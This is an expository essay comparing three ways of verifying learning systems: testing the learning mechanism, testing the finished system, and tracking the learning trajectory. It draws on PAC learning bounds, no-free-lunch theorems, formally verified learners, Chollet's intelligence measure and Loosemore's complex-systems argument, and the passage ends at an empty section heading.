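# Verifying what a system has learned: tests of the learning mechanism and evaluation of the whole learning trajectory

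## The question and the terms it uses

A learning system is a program or machine whose behaviour changes with experience. A simple example is an email filter that adjusts itself each time its user flags a message as junk. A neural network is more complex and has many adjustable weights, which a training program changes a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the training examples. Engineers deciding whether such a system is fit for use can test the procedure by which it learns, test what it has learned by the end, or track how it changes throughout learning. Researchers disagree about how far tests of the procedure can replace the other kinds of evidence, and about how useful it is to track the whole learning process.

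The *learning mechanism* is the procedure by which a system learns. In a neural network it comprises the update rule (the formula that turns an error into a change of weights), the architecture (how the weights connect) and the starting state. Some AI agents learn without changing their weights, by writing notes and consulting them on later tasks. Their learning mechanism is the rule for writing and using the notes. *End-state knowledge* is what the system can do and takes to be true when somebody judges it, including how it behaves in situations that its training never covered. A *learning trajectory* is the ordered series of states a learner passes through, together with the experience that produced each state.

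"Trajectory" has other uses in the literature. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses the word for the log of thoughts, actions and observations that an agent produces in a single task. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2024) uses it for a sequence of skills that build on one another, as walking builds on standing in a small child. A task log does not record how the agent came to act as it did, and a sequence of skills is at best a summary of a learning trajectory.

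*Verification* means showing that a system meets a stated requirement, either by testing particular cases or by proving that the requirement holds in every case the proof's assumptions allow. For the email filter, a requirement on the mechanism might be that flagging a message always lowers the score of similar messages. A requirement on the end state might be that after a month the filter lets through fewer than one junk message in a hundred. A requirement on the trajectory might be that the filter never blocked mail from the user's bank during that month. A filter that blocked the bank's mail for a week and then recovered would violate the trajectory requirement but could still pass the month-end test.

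Statisticians have long distinguished a learning mechanism from its products. Dietterich's *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (1998) gives two examples. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier on cells labelled by an expert, builds it into the instrument, and wants to know how accurate that one classifier is. A company that sells a self-adjusting junk-mail filter has to choose a learning algorithm instead, because the classifiers will be created later, on its customers' machines. Dietterich argued that judging an algorithm requires running it several times, since the resulting classifiers vary with the training examples and with random choices inside the algorithm. A good test of the mechanism therefore involves examining a sample of end states, even in this simple setting.

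### Turing's child machine

The problem is about as old as the idea of a learning computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) suggested that engineers should program a simple "child machine" and educate it, rather than try to program an adult mind directly. Turing named three components in the making of an adult mind: its initial state, its education, and its other experience. The engineering problem then had two parts, the child program and the teaching, which Turing thought "very closely connected". An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another and compare the results.

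Turing expected that a teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" the machine, yet able to some extent to predict its behaviour. He thought this would apply most strongly to the later education of a machine that had grown from a well-tried design. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer aims to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. So a tested mechanism would let the teacher predict some behaviour without seeing the inner state. Turing didn't say how much the teacher could predict, or how to check those predictions. His own evidence was slight. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

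Turing also addressed the apparent paradox that learning changes a machine's rules even though those rules describe completely how it will react, whatever its history. He answered that the underlying rules stay fixed, and that learning changes more modest rules that have "only an ephemeral validity". Tests of the fixed rules alone do not show which of these temporary rules the machine is following.

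### One mechanism, different end states

An end state is the product of the mechanism, the experience, the order of that experience, and chance. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) describes the training of a neural network as the repeated application of one map to the starting weights, with a separate term for everything random. Any step-by-step learner fits the same scheme:

*s*ₜ = *U*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *e*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

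Here *s*ₜ is the learner's state after step *t*, *e*ₜ is the experience at that step, *r*ₜ stands for the random choices, and *U* is the update rule. Computing the final state requires running *U* through every step in order. A test of the mechanism fixes *U* but not the experience, its order or the random choices.

Programmers control much of the chance in a training run with a *seed*, a number that fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. When the starting weights are random, only the particular draw counts as chance, because the method for drawing them is part of the mechanism. Even with the same seed, the hardware can introduce small variations.

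The order of evidence can matter even without randomness. Suppose a learner starts with rule A and switches rules after two counterexamples in a row. Evidence b counts against A, and evidence a counts against B. The count of counterexamples returns to zero after a switch or an example that fits the current rule. The table shows the current rule and the count after each example in two streams of evidence.

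| After example | Stream b, b, a, b, a | Stream b, a, b, a, b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | A, 0 | A, 0 |
| 1 | A, 1 | A, 1 |
| 2 | B, 0 | A, 0 |
| 3 | B, 1 | A, 1 |
| 4 | B, 0 | A, 0 |
| 5 | B, 1 | A, 1 |

A learner given the stream b, b, a, b, a ends with rule B, while one given b, a, b, a, b ends with rule A, although both streams contain three b's and two a's. The two learners run the same program, so both pass when an engineer checks that they start with A, count correctly, and reset and switch when they should. Three b's and two a's have ten possible orders, of which seven end in B and three in A, so someone who knows the mechanism and the five examples but not their order can only give odds on which rule the learner ends with.

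If the fault lies in the mechanism, a test for sensitivity to order would have given a useful warning. But both learners would have got the same result, so an engineer could not have used the test to find out which rule either of them ended with. Most neural networks would also fail it. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) explains that in the kind of optimisation problem that networks pose, two small updates can lead to different places depending on their order.

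How much the order of training examples matters in practice varies enormously. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973, using the same examples the same number of times and changing only their order. With either of two orders that stayed the same on every pass through the data, the networks reached 99.5% accuracy on test problems in fewer than 700 passes. With a fresh shuffle on each pass, accuracy was 0.30% after 5,000 passes. The task is small and very regular, and the training set held only 0.3% of the possible inputs, so the result shows that order can decide the outcome but not how often it does.

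Plaut found a much smaller effect. He gave four language models two further rounds of training as agents, one for safety and one for helpfulness, and tried both orders. When safety came first, 84% of the safety gain survived the helpfulness training, and when it came second, the models ended up close to models trained only for safety. In both orders, they finished nearer to the safety-trained models than to the helpfulness-trained ones. Plaut did not rule out that this was because his helpfulness training was weak.

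### Looking at the finished system

If the mechanism does not determine which rule a system has learned, researchers can test the system. The standard method is a *held-out test*, which uses examples that come from the same source as the training data but were not used in training. Two rules may agree on every example from that source, in which case a held-out test cannot distinguish them. They give different outputs only under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in which a system was trained and those in which it is tested or used.

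Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a real counterpart of the two-rule learner by training 270 small networks to classify strings of parentheses. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other requires proper nesting. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All the networks scored at least 99% on held-out strings. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but were improperly nested. One cluster of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, consistent with the counting rule, while another mostly rejected them, consistent with the nesting rule. A small third group classified strings by their first symbol alone. The mechanisms were not all identical, since the networks differed in depth and other settings, which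 had a large influence. But the researchers trained networks at each setting with five seeds for the starting weights and three for the order of the data, and among the deeper networks the seed helped to determine which rule emerged.

The shifted test worked because its designers knew which two rules to separate. Testers without that knowledge face the problem Turing illustrated with a small program he had written. It answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answers to untried numbers. Stefik and Price liken the common practice of writing test cases and patching whatever fails to whack-a-mole.

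### Three positions

There are three views about what verification requires. The *mechanism view* is that testing the learning mechanism is enough. The *finished-system view* is that testing both the mechanism and the finished system is necessary and enough. The *trajectory view* is that engineers must also evaluate the course of learning.

The mechanism view has a real advantage because mechanisms are short. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people understand those lines far better than anything about the network after learning. But this is an argument about understanding, and the part that is easiest to check may not be the part that a buyer needs to know about. The two streams are a counterexample to the mechanism view as a general claim about verification.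 The view still has some force where *path dependence* is low, meaning that the end state depends little on the order and route of learning. It also fits the situation of Dietterich's junk-mail company, which has no finished filters to test before the sale.

The finished-system view is much harder to refute. If the same five examples arrive in the order b, b, a, a, b, the learner switches to B after the second example and back to A after the fourth, and it ends with rule A and a count of one. The order b, a, b, a, b leads to exactly the same state, so the two learners will behave identically given the same future evidence. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis make the general point in terms of probability, saying that training depends on its history only when its present state is described incompletely. If the description includes the weights and everything else that the training program carries forward,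 such as running averages of past updates and the position in the data, the next step no longer depends on the past, and the history is not needed for prediction.

The toy learner's complete state is one letter and one digit, but nobody can read off a large network's state in this way. The case for the trajectory view starts from this difference. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should treat models as snapshots of a process and ask why a behaviour developed. Even for the toy learner, such an explanation includes facts that nobody could recover from the end state. In the stream b, b, a, b, a, the first two b's made the learner switch to B, and the fourth example kept it there by separating two a's that together would have switched it back.

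Studying how a system developed can also correct a mistaken reading of the finished system. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), the researcher Naomi Saphra gives the example of image-classifying networks in which single neurons respond strongly to one class of image, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential in the finished network. The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* argues more broadly that a pleasing story is hard to tell from a useful analysis without attention to how a system developed.

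Other arguments for the trajectory view are about timing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, favours watching for undesirable behaviour during training over relying on the final evaluation alone. The usual tool is the *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the learner at one moment, which researchers can test without changing the learner. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which checkpoints from partway through a language model's training were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the model would eventually memorise, although the predictions were still not good enough. Some systems also act while they learn. In the stream b, b, a, a, b, anyone who relied on the learner between the second example and the fourth was relying on rule B, which a test at the end would miss. Researchers who follow agents through many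 tasks also ask whether earlier learning helps with later tasks and whether later learning damages earlier skills. Richard Loosemore argued for developmental evidence from a different claim, that the behaviour of a complex system does not follow in any tractable way from its parts.

The two streams refute the mechanism view, but they do not establish the trajectory view. One well-chosen question to each finished learner is enough to expose how the learners differ, and the finished-system view already recommends asking such questions. To support the trajectory view, we need cases in which the mechanism passes its tests and the finished system passes thorough tests, but the record of learning still changes the verdict or makes it possible to reach the verdict early enough to matter.

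A record of learning is not always informative. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, argues that a check made midway through training is more likely to hold for the final model when path dependence is high, because early features persist. When path dependence is low, a late reorganisation can undo what the check found. Saphra has found that early events in training sometimes matter a lot, and sometimes do not matter when she expected them to. Outsiders can seldom tell which case they are in. As she told Quanta Magazine, companies that allow some access to a model's internals rarely release checkpoints from its training, and for large models the chance to compare more than one training run is even rarer.

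## What mathematical guarantees about a learner do and do not establish

The best evidence for the mechanism view is mathematical. For some learners, a proof shows that a mechanism with certain properties will nearly always produce an accurate end state, whichever examples it receives. An engineer who has checked those properties knows something about every system the mechanism has produced or will produce.

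### The "probably approximately correct" guarantee

Valiant (1984) introduced the framework in *A Theory of the Learnable*, where he asked which kinds of concept a machine could learn from examples in a feasible number of steps. He allowed the machine a small chance of failing altogether and, when it succeeded, a small proportion of wrong answers. A learner that meets this standard is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC.

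Take an email filter that picks its rule from a fixed list. Each rule labels every possible message as junk or not junk, and each has a code of 20 binary digits, so the list holds 2²⁰ rules, a little over a million. The user labels *m* messages, and the filter searches for a rule that fits them all. Suppose that

*m* ≥ (ln|*H*| + ln(1/*δ*)) / *ε*

Then, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the chosen rule has an error rate of at most *ε*. The error rate is the proportion of future messages that the rule gets wrong. *H* is the list of rules, which learning theorists call the hypothesis class, and |*H*| is the number of rules on it. *δ* is the tolerated chance that the labelled messages are so unrepresentative that the filter picks a rule with an error rate above *ε*.

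The guarantee assumes that the list is finite and that somebody fixed it before seeing the messages. It also assumes that every message has a definite correct label, and that the filter always finds a rule that fits all the labelled messages. Finally, it assumes that the labelled messages and the future ones are independent draws from a single source.

For an error rate of 5% (*ε* = 0.05) and a 1% chance of failure (*δ* = 0.01), ln|*H*| is 13.86 and ln(1/*δ*) is 4.61. Dividing their sum by 0.05 gives 369.4, so 370 labelled messages are enough.

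Schapire and Mittal (2013) prove this in a few lines in *COS 511*, a set of Princeton lecture notes. A rule with an error rate above 5% gets a random message right with probability below 0.95, so its chance of fitting 370 independent messages is below 0.95³⁷⁰, or about one in 175 million. There are at most 1,048,576 such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the messages is at most about 0.6%. Doubling the number of rules adds only 14 messages to the requirement, whereas halving the permitted error rate doubles the number of messages required.

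The proof does not depend on how the filter searches the list of rules. Two filters could try the rules in different orders and choose different ones, as the two toy learners did, and the guarantee would cover both. The engineer only has to check that the filter picks a rule from the list and that the rule fits the labelled messages. So testing the mechanism can be enough if the requirement is about average error and the assumptions hold.

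The guarantee gets weaker as the assumptions become more realistic. If no rule on the list is perfect, the filter can only pick the one with the fewest errors on the labelled messages. The University of Illinois's *Lecture 24* (2025) gives a bound for this case, which requires 3,833 messages for the same *ε* and *δ*. The bound ensures that every rule's error rate on the sample is within five percentage points of its true error rate, but even the best rule on the list may be poor.

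For a neural network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, there are 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and the formula requires more than 440 million examples. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes tighter bounds that depend on how far the trained network can be compressed. Nobody knows this before training, so a useful bound has to be calculated from the trained network. According to *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026), it is still unclear whether arguments of this general kind explain the success of practical networks.

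### What an average error rate leaves out

Suppose that 4% of all messages come from the user's bank. A filter that blocks all of these and gets everything else right has an error rate of 4%, which is within the guarantee. Any particular rule like this would probably not fit 370 labelled messages, since about 15 of them would come from the bank. But the proof has to cover a million rules at once, and it guarantees only that the chance of at least one rule with a 4% error rate fitting all 370 messages is no more than about 29%.

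An engineer who wants the filter to block at most 5% of the bank's mail could require an overall error rate of 0.2%, which takes 9,235 labelled messages. The engineer could instead apply the original guarantee to the bank's mail alone, which takes 370 messages from the bank and means sorting through roughly 9,250 to find them. Both methods involve about the same number of messages, and both require somebody to know beforehand that the bank's mail matters.

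The guarantee also fails under distribution shift. The PAC framework makes no assumptions about the source of examples, except that training examples and future cases come from the same one (University of Washington lecture notes). If the user changes jobs and the bank's share of the mail rises to 40%, the error rate of the filter that blocks the bank also rises to 40%, even though the filter hasn't changed. Similarly, the parentheses networks had the kind of accuracy that a PAC guarantee covers, but only on strings from the training source.

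The guarantee also does not cover the period before the last labelled message, when the filter may already be blocking mail. A different kind of theorem covers that period. Suppose the filter labels each message by a majority vote of the rules that have fitted every earlier message. Each wrong vote then eliminates at least half of those rules. If the filter starts with 2²⁰ rules and one of them is perfect, it can make at most 20 mistakes, whatever the order or source of the messages.

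This guarantee about the learning trajectory follows from the mechanism alone, so observation is not the only way to find out about the course of learning. But the guarantee limits only the number of mistakes, not their timing or content, so all 20 mistakes could involve messages from the bank in a single week. *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) also notes that the exact best possible limit is known for very few natural classes of rule.

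### No free lunch

All these guarantees require a list that contains a good rule. Listing every possible rule would ensure this, but then the learner could not learn anything. The *no-free-lunch theorems* make this precise.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which a learner predicts on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. Each learner is right on all three mornings in one history, on two mornings in three histories, on one morning in three histories, and on no mornings in one history. Averaged over the eight histories, every learner is right half the time, so one that predicts that the next breakfast will be like the last does no better than one that always predicts a change.

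So a learner's score depends on its environment as much as on the learner, and a claim that a learning mechanism is good is incomplete unless it names the environment. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses this dependence as a formula in which performance is the match between two lists of numbers, where one describes the learner and the other gives the probability of each possible target.

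The no-free-lunch theorems do not show that all learners are equally good in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that the theorems average over every possible history with equal weight, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data do not fit this assumption, because real datasets compress well, whereas random data can hardly be compressed at all. They also argue that neural networks favour simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for. When the team rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, networks built for computer vision still learned to predict the labels. This is good evidence that one mechanism can suit many environments, but it does not settle whether a trained model fails on cases from outside its training source, which Goldblum and colleagues treat as a separate question.

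Ebtekar and colleagues extend the objection to a learner's track record. Trusting a learner because it did well on past problems assumes that the next problem will resemble them, and the same counting argument applies to sequences of problems. They illustrate the difficulty with arithmetic modulo 19. A learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. One rule that fits is *f*(*x*) = *x*, which sends 0 to 0. Another is *f*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), which sends 0 to 9. Each belongs to a class of 361 rules, so the PAC formula gives the same result for both classes. Most people would choose the first rule, and they'd usually be right, but their preference doesn't come from the data or the theorem.

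Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a class of rules, and that theory can show such an algorithm does well relative to the class it was given. Somebody still has to show that the class suits the setting where the system will be used, and testing the algorithm by itself cannot show this.

### Learning algorithms with machine-checked proofs

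A mechanism can also fail because its code or the proof about it contains a mistake. *Proof assistants* such as Lean and Coq are programs that check every step of a formal proof, and researchers have used them on learning algorithms since at least 2017. The results are solid but narrower than the phrase "a proved-correct learner" suggests.

Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, built Certigrad, a system that computes the gradients used in training. A gradient measures how a small change in each weight would change the network's error. In the models they considered, the calculation involves random sampling, so any single gradient may be inaccurate. They proved in Lean that the gradients are unbiased, meaning their average over the random choices equals the true gradient. Proving this exposed two mistakes in their own code.

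The theorem has preconditions, for example that certain functions are differentiable, and the researchers checked these for the model they trained. It also assumes exact real numbers, but the running program used rounded numbers and an outside library for matrix arithmetic, neither of which the proof covered. The theorem concerns a single step of learning, so it does not establish that many steps lead to a good network, or which network they lead to. If Li and colleagues had trained their parentheses networks with verified gradients, they would still have had to find out which rule each network had learned.

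*A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps* (Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues, 2019) proves a guarantee about the result of learning. The learner estimates a threshold, such as the protein level below which a patient has a disease, by choosing the highest level among patients known to have the disease. The guarantee is that, for any distribution of protein levels, enough independent examples give an error rate of at most *ε* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. About 90 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 5% with 99% probability, even though there are infinitely many possible thresholds.

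The theorem is elementary, yet three standard textbooks either prove the closely related result for rectangles incorrectly or omit the hardest step. The faulty proof picks a range of values containing exactly a proportion *ε* of the population, but such a range may not exist. If half the population has a level of 0 and the other half has a level of 1, no range contains exactly a quarter. The result is still true, but such mistakes are a good reason to have computers check these proofs. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, also found unstated assumptions in standard textbooks when they formalised a much larger part of learning theory in Lean. Humans planned the proofs, and AI agents filled in the details.

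Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, used Lean to verify that two classic algorithms for learning by trial and error, Q-learning and linear temporal difference learning, converge with probability 1. This means that their estimates eventually settle, which is the closest these proofs come to making the learning trajectory irrelevant. However, Zhang left the speed of convergence to later work, so the theorem doesn't establish when a particular learner will be fit for use.

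Other guarantees are more specific to a particular training run. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2026) certifies *stability*, which is roughly how little the result of training changes when the training data change slightly. A stable learner's error on its training data is a better guide to its error on new data. The resulting bounds apply to a given model, algorithm and dataset, and are orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound computational methods. The largest cases were classifiers trained on top of large language models, which were themselves left unchanged.

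A certificate establishes only the statement it certifies. *TorchLean* (2026), which describes a framework for writing and verifying neural networks in Lean, gives the example of a valid proof that does not apply to the network in use because it is about a network that treats the edges of its input differently. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) certifies the value of a measurement that tends to go with good performance on new data, and states that the certificate does not prove the link between the two.

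### Scoring the learner: Chollet's measure

The most thorough attempt to define a score for the learner itself is *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. The paper separates the learner from the *skill program* it produces for a task. If the learner is a procedure for training networks to play games, the skill program is the frozen network that plays one game.

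He defines his terms using *algorithmic complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The solution to a task is the shortest program that reaches the required level of skill.

- *Priors* are the share of the information in the solution that the learner already has before training.
- *Experience* is the relevant new information that the learner receives during training, added up step by step and measured against the length of the solution.
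- *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that is still missing for somebody who has both the untrained learner and the shortest program that does perfectly in training. It is zero if the simplest way to do well in training is also good enough afterwards.

The learner's intelligence over a range of tasks is then

average over tasks of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ]

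where *GD* is generalization difficulty, *P* is priors and *E* is experience. *θ* is the required skill, and *ω* is the value that the evaluator places on reaching it. The sum runs over the courses of training, *C*, that bring the learner to that skill, each weighted by its probability *p*(*C*). If a fast learner absorbs what it needs in ten steps and a slow one needs a hundred steps of the same training, the slow one has used more experience for the same skill and scores lower.

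Chollet scores how well a system learns rather than how skilled it is, because developers can produce skill by writing the answers into the program or by supplying so much training data that the system rarely meets anything new. He notes that a simple lookup table, which matches each situation to the nearest one on record, could master any video game given unlimited data. He also cites OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. Within days of the public getting access to it, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

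The measure is also consistent with the no-free-lunch result, since it applies only to a stated range of tasks with stated values. But it was not meant to describe what a given learner now knows. A learner with a high score may be useless at a task it has not been trained on, and two copies of the same learner with different training have the same score but different skills. A low score does not show a lack of skill either, because a system that starts out able to do a task has almost nothing left to generalise and so scores poorly however well it performs. Because the score sums over courses of training, it also does not show whether a learner that usually reaches the required skill did so this time.

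No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so any score obtained in practice is an approximation. To estimate it, an evaluator would have to train the learner on many tasks, preferably several times each, and test the resulting skill programs. The measure therefore still depends on examining finished systems, although it is designed to assess the learner rather than its skill.

### Checking the finished system

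Testing a finished system can take much less data than proving a guarantee about its mechanism. The PAC formula requires 370 messages because the filter uses them to choose among a million rules. Once the filter has chosen a rule, the engineer can test that rule alone on fresh messages. A rule with an error rate above 5% has less than a 1% chance of getting 90 fresh messages right in a row. This test doesn't work on the original messages. Schapire and Mittal warn against a tempting proof that drops |*H*| from the original bound, which fails because the chosen rule depends on the messages used to judge it.

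Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff formalised interactive proofs for machine learning in 2021, as *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) recounts. A *prover* with plenty of data and computing power trains a model and offers it to a *verifier*, who has little of either and does not trust the prover. They exchange messages, and the verifier also draws some labelled examples independently. Under a sound procedure, the verifier accepts a good model from an honest prover with high probability and almost always rejects a bad one, whatever a dishonest prover does.

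When a perfect rule is known to exist, the verifier hardly needs the prover's help. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) shows that on the order of 1/*ε*² random examples are enough, however many input variables the rule has. Verification is harder when no rule is perfect. The verifier can easily confirm that the prover's rule has an error rate of, say, 8%, but the best available rule might have an error rate of 7% or 2%. The prover therefore has to supply evidence the verifier can check, showing that no other rule is much better. For some classes of rule, the verifier then needs less data than learning the rule would take.

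This supports the finished-system view, since the verifier can ignore how the prover trained the model. But the result has the same limits as the PAC guarantee. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) describes the aim as showing that a model is probably approximately correct for a given distribution and class of rules. A verified model can therefore still fail on the bank's mail or after a distribution shift.

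Testing from the outside also has a limit that more effort will not remove. Valiant considered a cipher that stays secure even against an attacker who can choose messages and see them encoded. If such ciphers exist, as cryptographers believe, some functions are easy to compute but impossible to learn from their outputs in a feasible time, even approximately. Turing made the same point informally when he challenged people to predict the replies of his sixteen-digit program. Computer scientists have since proved, under standard assumptions, that a finished model can have properties that no efficient test can detect.

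## The argument from complex systems and the demand for a developmental history

The learners in these proofs are simple enough to analyse. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher who drew heavily on cognitive psychology, argued in 2007 that a mechanism capable of human-level intelligence will not be. His subject was *artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, meaning a system that can deal with the whole range of problems that people deal with. The argument runs as follows:

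1. In a complex system, mathematical analysis often cannot derive the behaviour of the whole from the rules that the parts follow.
2. Intelligent systems need mechanisms of the tangled, nonlinear kind that make a system complex.
3. Researchers therefore have to judge a proposed mechanism by building whole systems and running them.

If Loosemore is right, an engineer could check every part of a learning mechanism and still not know what it will produce.

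### Deriving the whole from the rules

In posts to a mailing list about advanced AI, archived as *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, Loosemore (2006) used "complex" in a technical sense. He had in mind systems of many simple elements that compute, exchange messages and adapt. Most such systems behave chaotically and some freeze, but a few show orderly behaviour that nobody seems able to derive from the rules. His example was Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of cells. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The glider, a pattern of five live cells, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps, although none of the rules is about movement. Loosemore claimed that no function exists that takes the rules and returns all the regular forms. He didn't prove this, but argued from how few equations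 mathematicians can solve.

*Computational irreducibility*, a term from Stephen Wolfram, is a more exact idea. Israeli and Goldenfeld say in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that the only way to find the state of an irreducible system after a million steps is to work through all million.

A blogger replied to Loosemore in March 2008 that this kind of irreducibility is acceptable, because anyone who needs the answer can run the system. It also isn't a sign of bad design. A planning program searches through many plans, and its designers wouldn't need it if they could predict the result from the rules. The blogger added that computer scientists routinely prove properties of algorithms. For example, a short proof shows that the majority vote in the email filter makes at most 20 mistakes, without predicting which messages it will get wrong. But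 the blogger conceded that harder problems need rougher approximations, which seldom follow from the description of the problem, so experiment may have to take the lead in AGI.

Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether systems that look unpredictable in detail are also unpredictable at a coarser level. They used the 256 simplest *cellular automata*, rows of cells where each cell is on or off and its next value depends only on the current values of the cell and its two neighbours. They grouped the cells into blocks, discarded some of the information about each block, and looked for a rule that described the blocks correctly. They found such a rule for 240 of the 256 automata.

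Rule 146, one of the physicists' examples, produces patterns that look random. A cell is on at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. Working through the cases shows that three "on" cells in a row can arise only from five in a row. A solid run therefore loses one cell at each end at every step, so a run of 27 shrinks to a single cell after 13 steps, whatever the rest of the row contains. However, nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is the only one of the 256 rules with such a proof, and the only easily predictable fact the physicists found about it was the trivial one that a particular five-cell pattern never appears after the start.

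Requirements on learning systems are usually coarse too. The parentheses networks, for example, all met the coarse requirement of high held-out accuracy, whichever rule they had learned. Wilson (2005), in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, applied the same reasoning to safety. He wanted a guarantee only that a system's goals would stay within certain bounds, and was content for its thoughts and actions to be unpredictable. He had not built such a system, and said his belief that suitable techniques existed was a personal opinion. Irreducibility therefore does not rule out useful guarantees, but they require finding a coarse property that is predictable, and that property may not be the one that matters.

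### Tangled mechanisms and development

Loosemore answered that the blogger had missed the point of his argument, which was based on low-level mechanisms rather than the difficulty of tasks such as planning. In his view, these mechanisms contain the same troublesome features in every serious proposal for an intelligent system.

In April 2008 Loosemore listed four of these features. A mechanism has *memory* if it uses stored information about what it did earlier, and *development* if its character changes over time. It has *identity* if the result of an interaction depends on which individuals take part as well as on their types. It has *nonlinearity* if effects are not proportional to causes. He claimed that nobody understands any system whose components interact in all four ways.

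That claim is too strong. In the voting filter, each rule has its own record, the set of voters shrinks with experience, and a bare majority decides the outcome, yet the proof about its mistakes is a few lines long. A critic on a mailing list for AGI researchers objected that many working AI systems had all four features. Loosemore replied that he had never meant to rule out narrow systems, only their extension to AGI. In his view, developers hide the effects of complexity by running their systems briefly, in restricted environments, with symbols whose meanings the programmers supplied. The critic pointed to Google's search system, which arguably had all four features and had run stably for about a decade. The critic also complained, with good reason, that Loosemore had not said how large a system has to be, or how much of each feature it needs, before complexity causes problems.

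Loosemore's remark about development is more useful to a tester. He wrote in 2008 that when designers say their systems have none of these features, it is usually because they have left out how the systems develop, and that the features return once development is included. Neural networks fit this description well. Their code is short and clean, but during training each weight changes in response to all the others, and the trained network depends on that history. A *component test*, which examines one part in isolation, can miss faults that arise only when trained parts interact.

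Still, the argument supports only testing whole systems after they have learned, which is the finished-system view. An engineer who trains a network and then examines it thoroughly has built and run it, as Loosemore asked, without looking at any of its states during training.

### Whether evidence could refute the thesis

Loosemore suspected that an intelligent system might depend on a few mechanisms that make no sense at a high level. He imagined a system that is 99% understandable, with 1% that looks like noise. If researchers built a version without the noise, its intelligence would collapse. They would be unable to work out what to put back, because how the missing mechanisms look has no relation to what they do.

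Researchers in this position would see only slow progress and conclude that the problem was hard. Loosemore therefore thought that clear evidence for his thesis would never appear, even if it was true. He also said that fifty years of disappointing AI research were just what the thesis predicted. But slow progress is equally likely if the problem was simply hard, so those years do not favour either explanation.

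In 2006 he accepted that his thesis might be false and challenged his opponents to prove him wrong by showing him a system that forms new and increasingly abstract concepts, far from its original programming, through contact with a rich environment. The system could not contain any code that was liable to make it complex. That condition is a problem because his list of suspect features is so broad that almost any successful learner would have them, and he could then count it as one more complex system that works. His claim about method is easier to refute. He held that researchers cannot take a design that works in narrow circumstances and generalise and adjust it until it has general intelligence, and a working system built this way could show that they can.

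Loosemore also wrote that no engineer had ever tried to make one of these artificial complex systems behave in a way chosen beforehand. The Game of Life is a counterexample. In *What Can We Learn about Engineering & Innovation from Half a Century of the Game of Life*, Wolfram describes people who combine human effort and automated search to pursue objectives they have already thought of. Their method is close to the one Loosemore recommended, since automated search means running many patterns.

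In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith argued that AGI is impossible because the brain is a complex system and mathematics cannot predict such systems. Loosemore did not go so far, and believed that other approaches could produce AGI. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that the book shows only that AGI is practically impossible with current mathematics, and that AGI may not need perfect models. His example was self-driving cars, which could be acceptable if they had fewer serious accidents overall than human drivers, even if some were of new kinds. Testers can count accidents without a theory of how the car works, but the count applies only to conditions similar to those tested.

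### Tricky cognitive synergy

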